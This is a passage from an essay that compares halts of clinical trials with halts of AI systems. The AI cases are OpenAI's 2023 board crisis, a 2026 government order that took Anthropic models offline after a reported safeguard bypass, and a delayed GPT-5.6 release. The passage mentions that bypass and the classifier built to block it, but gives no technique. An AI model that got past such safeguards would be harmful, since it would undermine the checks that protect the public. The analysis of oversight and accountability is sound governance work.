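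ln(hazard ratio) ≈ ln 1.335 − 2.58 × √(0.046² + 0.064²) ≈ 0.086

This gives a hazard ratio of about 1.09, or 1.13 if the committee had treated the Lancet's figure as exact. From either figure, a reader could have inferred that hydroxychloroquine did not seem to be saving lives. Horby and Landray (2020) were more careful, saying only in *Statement from the Chief Investigators* that the Lancet's findings were "not consistent" with RECOVERY's. But they also posted the committee's letter on the trial's website.

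The committee met again on June 4 at the regulator's request and this time advised the investigators to look at the results. The investigators closed the hydroxychloroquine part of the trial and published the figures the next day. *No clinical benefit from use of hydroxychloroquine in hospitalised patients with COVID-19* (Horby and Landray, 2020) reported that 25.7% of 1,542 patients on the drug had died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of 3,132 on usual care. The hazard ratio was 1.11 (0.98 to 1.26), so the drug had no useful effect on survival and might have done slight harm.

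By then, the Lancet study had collapsed. In an open letter, *Concerns regarding the statistical analysis and data integrity* (2020), researchers questioned the data, and The BMJ's *Covid-19* counted 146 signatories. The study's authors published a correction, but one signatory said it addressed only one of the letter's ten concerns. Three of the four authors then arranged an independent review of the data. Surgisphere, which the fourth author had founded, refused to give the reviewers the full data set, citing client agreements and confidentiality. Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020), in *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19*, withdrew the paper on June 5 because they could no longer vouch for the data.

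The study also disrupted trials other than Solidarity. France's regulator suspended enrolment in hydroxychloroquine trials, according to *COVID-19 therapeutics*, and the Oxford page introducing *An open letter to Richard Horton, editor of The Lancet* (2020) says that the study had alarmed patients in trials. Solidarity's monitoring committee found no reason to change the trial, and WHO resumed enrolment on June 3, after 11 days. WHO permanently ended the hydroxychloroquine part on June 17, after data from both Solidarity and RECOVERY had shown no reduction in deaths (dates from WHO's *Rolling updates on coronavirus disease (COVID-19)*, 2020).

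WHO's pause is easier to defend than the naproxen warning. It was short, WHO explained it honestly, and a 34% increase in deaths would have been a disaster if real. Still, the monitoring committee should have reviewed the trial's data first. RECOVERY's committee needed only a weekend, although its task was easier because it already held reviews every two weeks, and many of Solidarity's patients did not yet have an outcome. WHO could have given its committee three or four days before deciding.

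RECOVERY's investigators assigned only 155 more patients to hydroxychloroquine between May 13 and the closure. If the drug really raised the death rate by 2.2 percentage points, about three of them died because of it. Halting recruitment would still have let the investigators collect outcomes from patients already in the trial, which provided much of the new information. But patients and doctors in RECOVERY knew who was getting the drug, and a public halt would probably have led many doctors to stop giving it at once. The trial might then never have settled a question that affected patients worldwide.

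### The oestrogen-alone trial

The Women's Health Initiative tested hormone treatment after the menopause in two trials. One gave 16,608 women either oestrogen with a progestogen or a placebo. The other gave oestrogen alone or a placebo to 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. A single monitoring board oversaw both trials, and staff at the government institute that sponsored them also saw the interim data.

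In 2000 and 2001, the board recommended telling the women that the hormones were no longer likely to protect their hearts, but that the trials would continue because the overall balance of risks was uncertain, according to *Experiences of a long-term randomized controlled prevention trial in a maiden environment*. In July 2002, it recommended ending the combined-hormone trial because the increase in breast cancer had passed the limit set in advance and an index of overall health also showed more harm than benefit.

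The NIH decided to stop the oestrogen-alone trial in February 2004, about a year before its planned end, with the board divided over whether to stop. A later analysis, *Impact of Cyclooxygenase Inhibitors in the Women's Health Initiative Hormone Trials*, attributes the first halt to the board's recommendation and the second to the NIH, which acted because of an increased risk of stroke and a lack of protection for the heart. The main results appeared in the medical journal JAMA that April.

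*A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* reports that women on oestrogen had strokes at a rate 35% higher than women on placebo (hazard ratio 1.35, 95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.70). The z-score is about 2.5 and the p-value about 0.011. According to *Menopausal hormone therapy and primary liver cancer*, the planners had chosen to monitor coronary heart disease for benefit and breast cancer for harm, and stroke was one of at least four secondary outcomes. With six chances to find a difference, a p-value of 0.011 is weaker evidence. Multiplying it by six, a crude but common correction, gives 0.07.

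That correction is too harsh here, because the combined-hormone trial and a separate trial of oestrogen had already linked the hormones to more strokes. The NIH could also argue that healthy women were taking the drug mainly to prevent heart disease, that it wasn't doing so, and that one more year was unlikely to change this. If so, even a modest risk of stroke is hard to justify.

The case for continuing was that oestrogen might have other benefits, and that the board could have told the women about the strokes and let them choose, as it had with the earlier bad news. Later evidence gives some support to the idea of other benefits. *Revisiting Estrogen for the Treatment of Endocrine-Resistant Breast Cancer* reports that several follow-ups found less breast cancer among the women who had taken oestrogen alone. But *Updates in Hormone Replacement Therapy for Survivors of Gynecologic Cancers*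 reports that follow-up data presented in 2024 showed more ovarian cancer and more deaths from it. Researchers still disagree about whether the treatment is safer for women who start it soon after the menopause, and only 31% of the women in this trial were in their fifties when they joined.

These discoveries were still possible after the halt because about 78% of the surviving women agreed to further follow-up. The halt shortened treatment by about a year, which would probably have added little evidence about long-term use. The women had taken oestrogen for a median of 5.9 years, and had taken more than 80% of their pills for a median of only 3.5 years.

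On balance the NIH's 2004 decision seems reasonable, but it is harder to trust than the 2002 halt, when outsiders knew that an independent board had found that a limit had been passed. In 2004 the NIH, as sponsor, acted on its own judgement after experts with the same data had failed to agree. Publishing the arguments on both sides, without names, would have let readers see whether the experts disagreed about the evidence or about how much risk the women should bear.

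The conflict was sharper in WISDOM, a British trial of hormone treatment. After the American trial was halted in 2002, WISDOM's investigators asked to continue, and both the steering committee and the monitoring committee supported them. The Medical Research Council, the trial's public funder, closed it that October. The council paid for closing visits and some statistical help, but key staff found other jobs before anyone could code and analyse the data, which delayed the main results for years (*The Women's international study of long-duration oestrogen after menopause (WISDOM)*).

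### What the disputes have in common

Weak evidence only partly explains the dispute over halting the oestrogen trial. The z-score for strokes on oestrogen was about the same as that for deaths in ACCORD, and close to the 2.7 for torcetrapib. But in the ACCORD and torcetrapib trials, the sponsor could cite a clear recommendation from a board that had seen the unblinded data.

In ADAPT, by contrast, the steering committee, the institute, the NIH director's office and the monitoring committee's chair were all involved, and two years later people were still arguing about which of them had stopped the trial. Breitner and colleagues believed that investigators had the final responsibility for participants, while Nissen thought they should have refused to let officials near the data. Both positions are respectable, but a trial needs to choose one before it starts. A charter can't make a funder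 keep paying, as WISDOM's committees discovered, but it could require a funder that doesn't follow the committee's advice to publish that advice along with its own reasons.

News from outside the trials prompted the decisive reviews in both ADAPT and RECOVERY. An unplanned review prompted by outside news is less suspect than one prompted by the trial's own results, but it matters more whether the reviewers know what they are looking for. RECOVERY's committee had a specific figure to test, the 34% increase in deaths reported in the Lancet, and an outcome chosen at the start of the trial. ADAPT's investigators had neither for naproxen. A charter could prepare for outside news by stating who will review the data, how quickly, and on which outcomes.

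The people who made the strongest public claims showed the least evidence. The NIH announced a risk from naproxen but did not quantify it, and the Lancet study gave precise numbers from data that nobody could inspect. AstraZeneca's monitoring board objected to a milder case of making strong claims while showing little evidence. WHO avoided this problem by describing its pause as a precaution and saying that it could not see its own trial's results.

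Secrecy alone does not distinguish good decisions from bad ones. RECOVERY's committee and Surgisphere both refused to hand over data, citing confidentiality. But the committee's members had no part in running the trial, and two statisticians had programmed the analysis separately and compared their results, according to *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*. Others could also check the committee's claim twelve days later, when the investigators published the death rates. Surgisphere refused even a private review by independent experts, so its co-authors could not find out whether the data were real.

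## What happened when AI overseers acted without showing their evidence?

In the trial disputes, the data on the halted treatment eventually came out, even if it took two years. AI overseers have so far been less open. In 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive with almost no explanation. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and two weeks later it persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of a new model.

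### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board announced that it had dismissed Sam Altman because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples. The board belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company, and its duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. Four of its six members voted for the dismissal: OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three directors from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The other two were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, who resigned the same day.

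Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of Altman's removal only minutes before the public. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The employees also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

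The board removed an executive rather than halting a training run or a release. Emmett Shear, whom it appointed interim chief executive during the crisis, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. But the board explained so little that many people assumed it had. Reuters reported that researchers had sent the board a letter warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity, while The Verge cited a source who said the board had never received such a letter.

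Later accounts suggest two reasons for the directors' silence. Before the vote, they feared that Altman would outmanoeuvre them if he learned of their plans. Sutskever testified to this in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had written the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, and had sent it as a disappearing email so that it would not leak. After the vote, the directors wanted to protect a source. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that some of their most detailed evidence had come from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that they felt unable to say so. They had just made her interim chief executive and were relying on her to calm the staff, but she soon joined the campaign to bring Altman back.

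Sutskever's testimony also showed that some of the evidence was weak. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, and Sutskever admitted he believed some second-hand claims without checking them with the people involved. Toner gave firmer examples in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The last point matters most for oversight because a board that relies on managers for evidence cannot judge safety if those managers mislead it.

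OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that the old board had acted within its powers after a breakdown in trust, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not led to the dismissal. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the directors had acted without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders could not check these conclusions either.

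Protecting Murati was a good reason to withhold the screenshots, but not to withhold everything. The directors could have explained on the first day how they had learned about ChatGPT and the startup fund. They knew this firsthand, so the explanation would have exposed no one. They could also have suspended Altman and hired the law firm before deciding whether to dismiss him. This might not have been enough, given how much money the employees stood to lose. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the company could not function without its staff, and the directors had given them no reason to accept the decision. The directors also lacked the backing a monitoring committee has when it recommends a halt, since the sponsor knows that a regulator may later examine the committee's evidence.

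### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Claude Fable 5 was available to the general public and had safeguards that passed risky requests to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems. A person close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times about the planned release and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

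Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had reported a way past Fable's safeguards. According to Herrera and Nolan (2026) in *The week that changed AI*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the report on Thursday, June 11, during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials, according to Axios.

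According to Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes at 1 p.m. on Friday to take down both models because of a "national security threat". A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a government licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. The letter did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and used export law because it was the tool they had.

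In a letter to Anthropic, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which draws on a copy seen by Bloomberg. The government did not publish the letter. It was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company privately that it needs an export licence. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to China.

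Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Lutnick had cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China. But the letter did not identify any such use of the models, and the restriction applied to foreigners from every country.

Lawyers disagreed about whether export law applied. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as exporting it. Fable's users receive its answers, not the model itself, so the Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat access as a release. The government could reply that a rival can use enough of a model's answers to train a copy. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the government's authority was at least plausible because some answers might themselves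 count as controlled technology. But he also noted that the House of Representatives had found it necessary in January to pass a bill extending export controls to remote access.

### What each side said about the evidence

Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* the same day. It said the government had provided only verbal evidence of a possible bypass, though the company had also read a report it believed was behind the order. It considered the bypass narrow and the weaknesses in the report minor, and said other public models could find them too. It knew of no bypass that had led to harm. It argued that no developer can yet make safeguards impossible to bypass, so applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases,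 but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

Officials gave a very different account. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's response to the problem had caused the order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). David Sacks, an administration adviser, wrote that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" (quoted in Rozenshtein). Fortune reported that senior officials called the export controls a last resort (*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026).

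| Disputed point | Government officials and people close to them | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Talks before the letter | Officials spent hours early on Friday asking the company to withdraw the model | The government called at 1 p.m. with a deadline and no details |
| Willingness to act | The company dismissed the problem and refused to fix it or withdraw the model | The company never refused to fix anything |
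| Access to the chief executive | The company said he was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes |
| Danger of the bypass | It could give users a working cyber weapon | It gave users nothing that other public models could not |

Outsiders could not settle even the simplest of these disputes. A dated written notice describing the problem in general terms would have settled the first dispute, and probably the second, without revealing how to get past the safeguards.

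The argument about danger is harder to judge because the two sides were partly discussing different things. An official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats, because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. Both sides could be right, since the official's claim was about everything the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed completely, while Anthropic was describing only what this bypass had unlocked. The important question is whether finding one narrow bypass within days of the launch made a much wider one likely. Anthropic thought it did not, and said that testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal bypass without finding one. The government never published its own estimate of that likelihood.

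Later evidence mostly supports Anthropic's view of this bypass. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that all eight other models it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could match the most serious result in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had given Moussouris the report.

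The best independent evidence should have come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's own testing body. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the halt and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But when members of Congress asked in July who had analysed the danger, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pointed to CAISI too (S&P Global (2026)). If CAISI thought the original safeguards were that strong, its assessment was a poor basis for the halt. A published summary of the assessment would have shown whether Anthropic was describing it fairly.

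### Why the reasons mattered

Officials gave several reasons for the halt besides the bypass. One complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic. Another said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks, according to an Axios report quoted by Transformer.

The government also had an older grievance. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A person close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company's access when the government asked.

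Each of these reasons requires a different remedy. Anthropic could fix a bypass, but only the government could strengthen its own defences, and nobody could say when Anthropic had become serious enough. Because Lutnick's letter mentioned none of these problems, Anthropic could not tell what would end the halt. Two weeks later, the Foundation for American Innovation wrote in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that even the administration did not seem to know which safety standards would satisfy it.

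The government's silence also encouraged suspicion that the export order was retaliation. Anthropic had been fighting the Defense Department since February, when the department labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes, and several companies had raised the alarm, so the security concern was probably real. But a government that already has a quarrel with a company needs to give especially clear reasons for acting against it.

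A quick halt was reasonable in some respects. Within a day, several companies had told officials that something was wrong with the safeguards on a powerful hacking tool. Delay would give criminals time to exploit any real problem, whereas a mistaken halt would cause most users to lose a model they had had for three days, and they could go back to an older one. The same imbalance allows trial committees to stop a trial for harm on weaker evidence than they need to stop it for benefit. The comparison is imperfect because the halt also took Mythos away from organisations that were using it to repair software. The need for speed also does not explain why the government could not give Anthropic a written description of the problem it was supposed to fix.

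### Congress and the courts

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what facts justified the order, who had tested the model, whether other models had the same abilities, what conditions would end the restriction, and who would decide. They wanted answers by June 26 and suggested a classified meeting if necessary. Secrecy was therefore no obstacle to answering, since members of Congress could have examined sensitive evidence in private and then told the public whether it supported the halt.

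At the July hearing, Kessler told the House foreign affairs committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. He denied that the order was based on Jassy's call. "It was based on our evaluation of the risks," he said. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement.

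The order also led to a lawsuit, though not from Anthropic. On June 23 a company called Legion Legaltech sued the government, arguing among other things that Fable's answers were informational material that the government could not restrict. Lutnick lifted the restrictions a week later.

### How the models came back

On June 26 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and allowed it to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On June 30 he dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day.

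What is known about the conditions comes mainly from Anthropic. It had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The company made four broader commitments:

- early government access to its most capable models and their safeguards
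- prompt warnings about serious bypasses and misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work on a common security standard for all developers

None of these commitments was necessary to fix the bypass, so the government apparently got more than a repair from the halt. The commitments may well make the next release safer. But if an overseer can use a halt to win unrelated concessions, outsiders will find it harder to believe that the danger was its only motive.

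Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would score how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on the first measure. The proposal is a useful start on a stopping boundary for this kind of danger, but Anthropic was helping to write it just after being subject to a halt. The proposal also describes how developers should respond to a bypass, but it doesn't specify what score would justify a government halt.

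The bypass did not need to stay secret for long, because Anthropic had blocked it by the end of June. From July, the government could have published its assessment with little risk if it left out any details that might work on other models.

### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 when the government intervened again. On June 26, the company announced that, at the government's request, only "a small group of trusted partners" would get the model at first, and that it had told the government who they were. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports both statements. The government approved a broad launch on July 8, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

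OpenAI explained itself only by citing the government's request, so customers did not learn what the government feared. OpenAI had no order to challenge in court. Perez traces the government's leverage to the voluntary testing agreement that OpenAI signed in 2024, and describes the company as complying under protest. But the request came two weeks after the order against Anthropic, when refusing would have looked risky. Kessler made the threat fairly plain in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

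The delay was still much less disruptive than the withdrawal of Fable. It lasted less than two weeks and came before the launch, so the public did not lose a product it had started to rely on. A limited release also lets a developer discover problems while relatively few people have the model. Anthropic had chosen this approach itself for its first Mythos model in April. But the government can influence who gets access. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, warns that a president could give political allies early access to a powerful model and keep it from opponents. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but nobody could check without knowing how officials approve the partners.

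The president's June executive order required a voluntary testing framework, due by August 1, that was supposed to make such decisions more orderly. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the export order came before this process existed. On August 3, an official confirmed that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

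The tests and thresholds are classified. The White House did not publish the framework itself, although it is not classified, Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. After officials met technology companies on August 4, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the plan would leave out cheaper models whose weights anyone can download. A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

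The tests should be kept secret because developers could otherwise train their models to pass them. It is less clear whether the thresholds should be secret too. Publishing a threshold might show an enemy which attacks the government is least ready for, but a developer that doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether its model needs more protection. In a clinical trial, the committee keeps the data confidential, but the sponsor knows and has agreed to the stopping boundary.

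Hiding the unclassified part is hardest to justify. The government could say which official makes the final decision, what happens if testing takes more than 30 days, and how a developer can appeal, without revealing any test questions. Stan argues that secrecy also favours the largest companies, because they have seen the rules while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A small developer has to guess whether the reported exemption covers its model.

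### Comparing the three cases

| | Altman's dismissal | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Clear power to dismiss the chief executive | Export law, which lawyers dispute | A request, backed by a voluntary agreement |
| Rule set beforehand | No published standard for dismissal | None for a bypass of safeguards | The testing framework was not finished |
| Reasons given | One sentence about candour | National security, with details only by word of mouth | The company cited the government's request |
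| Outside review | A law firm, after Altman's return | Questions in Congress and a private lawsuit, after the halt | No formal review before the launch |
| Route back | Negotiation under threat of mass resignations | Negotiation, a new classifier and wider commitments | Government approval after 12 days |

Legal authority did not determine which overseers got their way. OpenAI's board had the clearest authority of the three but lost within five days, because the company's staff could leave. The Commerce Department's authority was doubtful, but Anthropic faced criminal penalties and complied the same evening. In the GPT-5.6 case, a request was enough to secure compliance. Compliance is therefore poor evidence that a company thought a halt was justified. Anthropic complied while saying publicly that the government was wrong.

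The lack of a prior rule did more damage in the Fable case than in the other two. No board can list in advance every reason it might dismiss an executive, and a two-week delay before a launch does limited harm even if the reason for it is weak. But Anthropic had spent months preparing safeguards that it knew somebody would eventually get past, and had said so at the launch. The government could have told the company beforehand how serious a bypass would have to be to trigger a withdrawal, and how much time the company would get to fix one.

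All three decisions ended through private bargaining, although in the Fable case others could at least test one technical change, the new classifier. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) reports that Lutnick wrote on June 30 that a licence was "no longer required". He had never said publicly what would end the restriction, so outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier, Anthropic's promises or two more weeks to strengthen the government's own defences changed his mind.

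## When should outsiders accept a halt they cannot check?

Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours of the government's letter, while telling the public that the government was wrong. Anyone who hears of a halt like this has to judge separately whether the system was probably dangerous and whether the halt was legitimate, meaning that the people bound by it had reason to accept it even if they disagreed. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* illustrates the difference with a criminal trial, where people can accept a fair court's "not guilty" verdict as legitimate and still believe that the defendant did it. A halt can also be illegitimate even though the system really is dangerous, as when the official who orders it has no authority to do so.

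### The halt as evidence

Outsiders may know nothing except that an overseer halted a system, but that fact is itself evidence. Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 AI systems, of which 50 are dangerous, and halts 45 of those 50. If it also halts 2% of the 950 safe systems, it makes 19 false halts. Of its 64 halts, 45 are then correct, so a system that it halts has about a 70% chance of being dangerous. If it halts 20% of the safe systems, it makes 190 false halts, and the chance is only 45 in 235, or about 19%. The general formula is Bayes' rule:

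P(dangerous | halt) = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

Here p is the share of systems that are dangerous (5%), s is the share of dangerous systems that the overseer halts (90%), and f is the share of safe systems that it halts.

Doubling the false-halt rate, f, reduces the odds of danger as much as halving s, the share of dangerous systems the overseer catches. But a competent overseer will presumably catch at least half of them, so differences in s can change the odds by a factor of two at most. The false-halt rate could easily be 1% for one overseer and 20% for another, so it is more important to know.

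Political motives raise an overseer's false-halt rate. Suppose the careful overseer, with its 2% rate, has quarrelled with a developer, and there is a 10% chance that it will halt the developer's system regardless of the test results. Its false-halt rate for that developer rises to about 12%, and the chance that a halted system is dangerous falls from 70% to 29%. Officials who dislike a company may read ambiguous results less generously, so the rate can rise even if nobody invents evidence. The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic therefore made the Fable order weaker evidence of danger, even if the dispute did not influence the order.

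Commercial motives can have the same effect, for instance if an overseer relies on warnings from a developer's competitors. They usually have the opposite effect when the developer is its own overseer. Suppose a company halts only 30% of its dangerous systems and 0.2% of its safe ones, because every halt costs it money. A system it halts has an 89% chance of being dangerous. But 3.6% of the systems it lets through are also dangerous, compared with 0.5% for the careful overseer, so its decision to continue offers little reassurance.

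Outsiders cannot work out the false-halt rate by counting halts. An overseer that halts 235 of 1,000 systems might be the careless one above, halting 45 of 50 dangerous systems and 190 safe ones, so that only 19% of its halts are right. It might also be an excellent overseer in a more dangerous field, halting 225 of 250 dangerous systems and only 10 safe ones, so that 96% are right. Watching for later harm doesn't help much either, because a halted system can't do any, whether or not it was dangerous.

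Outsiders therefore need to see the evidence behind past halts. If they examine ten and find all of them sound, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 26% of the overseer's halts are mistaken. After 30 sound halts, the limit falls to about 10%. This works only if the overseer opens every file or a random sample, since otherwise it could choose its best cases. Trial committees build up such a record almost automatically, because sponsors usually publish the trial results. AI overseers have made few public halts and have not fully opened the evidence behind any of the best-known ones, so for now outsiders can only guess how often those overseers are mistaken.

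### What would make a halt legitimate?

Health services face a similar problem when they refuse to pay for a treatment. Patients who lose out want reasons, and reasonable people disagree about which principles should decide. In the 1990s the ethicist Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed that people could at least agree on a fair process. They call their approach "accountability for reasonableness". Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, give four conditions, which Charlton (2021), in *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles*, also sets out. A halt on closed evidence meets them only partly:

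| Condition | What it requires | How a halt on closed evidence does |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The decision and its grounds are public | The overseer can publish its rule and the kind of danger, but not the proof |
| Relevance | Fair-minded people would agree that the grounds bear on the decision | Outsiders can judge the stated grounds, but not whether they were the real ones |
| Appeal | People can challenge the decision, and new evidence can change it | The developer can appeal only if it knows what it has to answer |
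| Enforcement | Somebody makes sure that the decision-maker meets the other conditions | This works if the enforcer can see the closed evidence |

On a strict reading, the first condition rules out all closed evidence. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* states that "justice cannot abide secrets where people's well being is concerned". *Ethics of access to newly approved expensive medical treatments* criticises the Dutch government on this ground for keeping the results of its drug-price negotiations secret, which prevents outsiders from judging whether a decision to fund a drug was reasonable.

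Courts have been more flexible. *Health technology appraisal and the courts* (Syrett, 2010) compares lawsuits against the agencies that recommend which drugs public health systems should fund. In Australia, an expert committee rejected Viagra partly because patients had used a rival treatment far more than the rival's maker had predicted. The committee had not told Pfizer that it would rely on this, and an appeal court found that unfair. But when the same committee cut the first prescription of an anti-smoking drug from 120 tablets to 30, citing anecdotal reports of waste, the manufacturer lost. It had not seen the details of the reports, but it knew the committee was worried about waste.

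English courts required more disclosure when the secret was a method. NICE, England's drug-appraisal body, refused to give the company Eisai a working version of the economic model behind a decision on dementia drugs. The Court of Appeal ordered its release because nobody could test the model's reliability without running it. In a second case, NICE had promised to keep a model confidential, and the judge ruled that it should have pressed for permission to disclose it. In a third case, NICE lawfully withheld its modified version of a company's own model because the company could run alternatives on the original.

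For AI, these rulings suggest that a developer should always be told what the overseer is worried about, even if it never sees the evidence. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic would not meet that standard. An overseer that has promised a source confidentiality should also ask whether the source will release it from the promise. However, these rights belong to the affected company and do little for the public. Syrett observes that the courts value disclosure mainly because it lets the parties take part in the decision.

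According to *The ethical canary*, Daniels and Sabin's relevance condition leaves unclear what counts as a relevant reason. This is less of a problem for a halt than for a drug budget, because almost everyone agrees that a serious danger is relevant. People disagree more about how much danger is too much, so the threshold should be public. Charlton's study of NICE shows how an agency can be open about its procedures and still obscure the grounds for its decisions. Procedure took up 15% of NICE's 2008 statement of principles and 45% of its 2020 replacement, while the share on those grounds fell from 50% to 32%. NICE also deleted a reference to its special rule for dying patients from the final draft. An AI overseer could likewise publish long documents about its committees and meetings without saying what would make it halt a system.

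The political theorist Dennis Thompson demands less than Daniels and Sabin. He argues in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that a democracy may keep secrets where it has to, as long as the decision to keep them is public. In an earlier book, he and Amy Gutmann argue that citizens should be able to judge the policy in advance and review the details afterwards. They call a secret shallow if people know it exists and deep if they don't. Interim data in a trial are a shallow secret, because the trial's charter lists who will see them and patients can learn this before they join. Anthropic's decision to undo part of a model's training was a deep secret until the company disclosed it months later.

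A vague policy can easily pass Thompson's test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) discusses this weakness in an older test by Kant, who held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle could not survive being made public. The police cannot announce the date of a raid, but they can announce that they carry out surprise raids. Similarly, a government can announce that it will halt AI systems when national security requires it, but that policy would cover both an honest halt and a vindictive one. Outsiders can tell the two apart only if the published rule specifies the kind of danger, the official who decides and the longest time a halt can last before someone reviews it.

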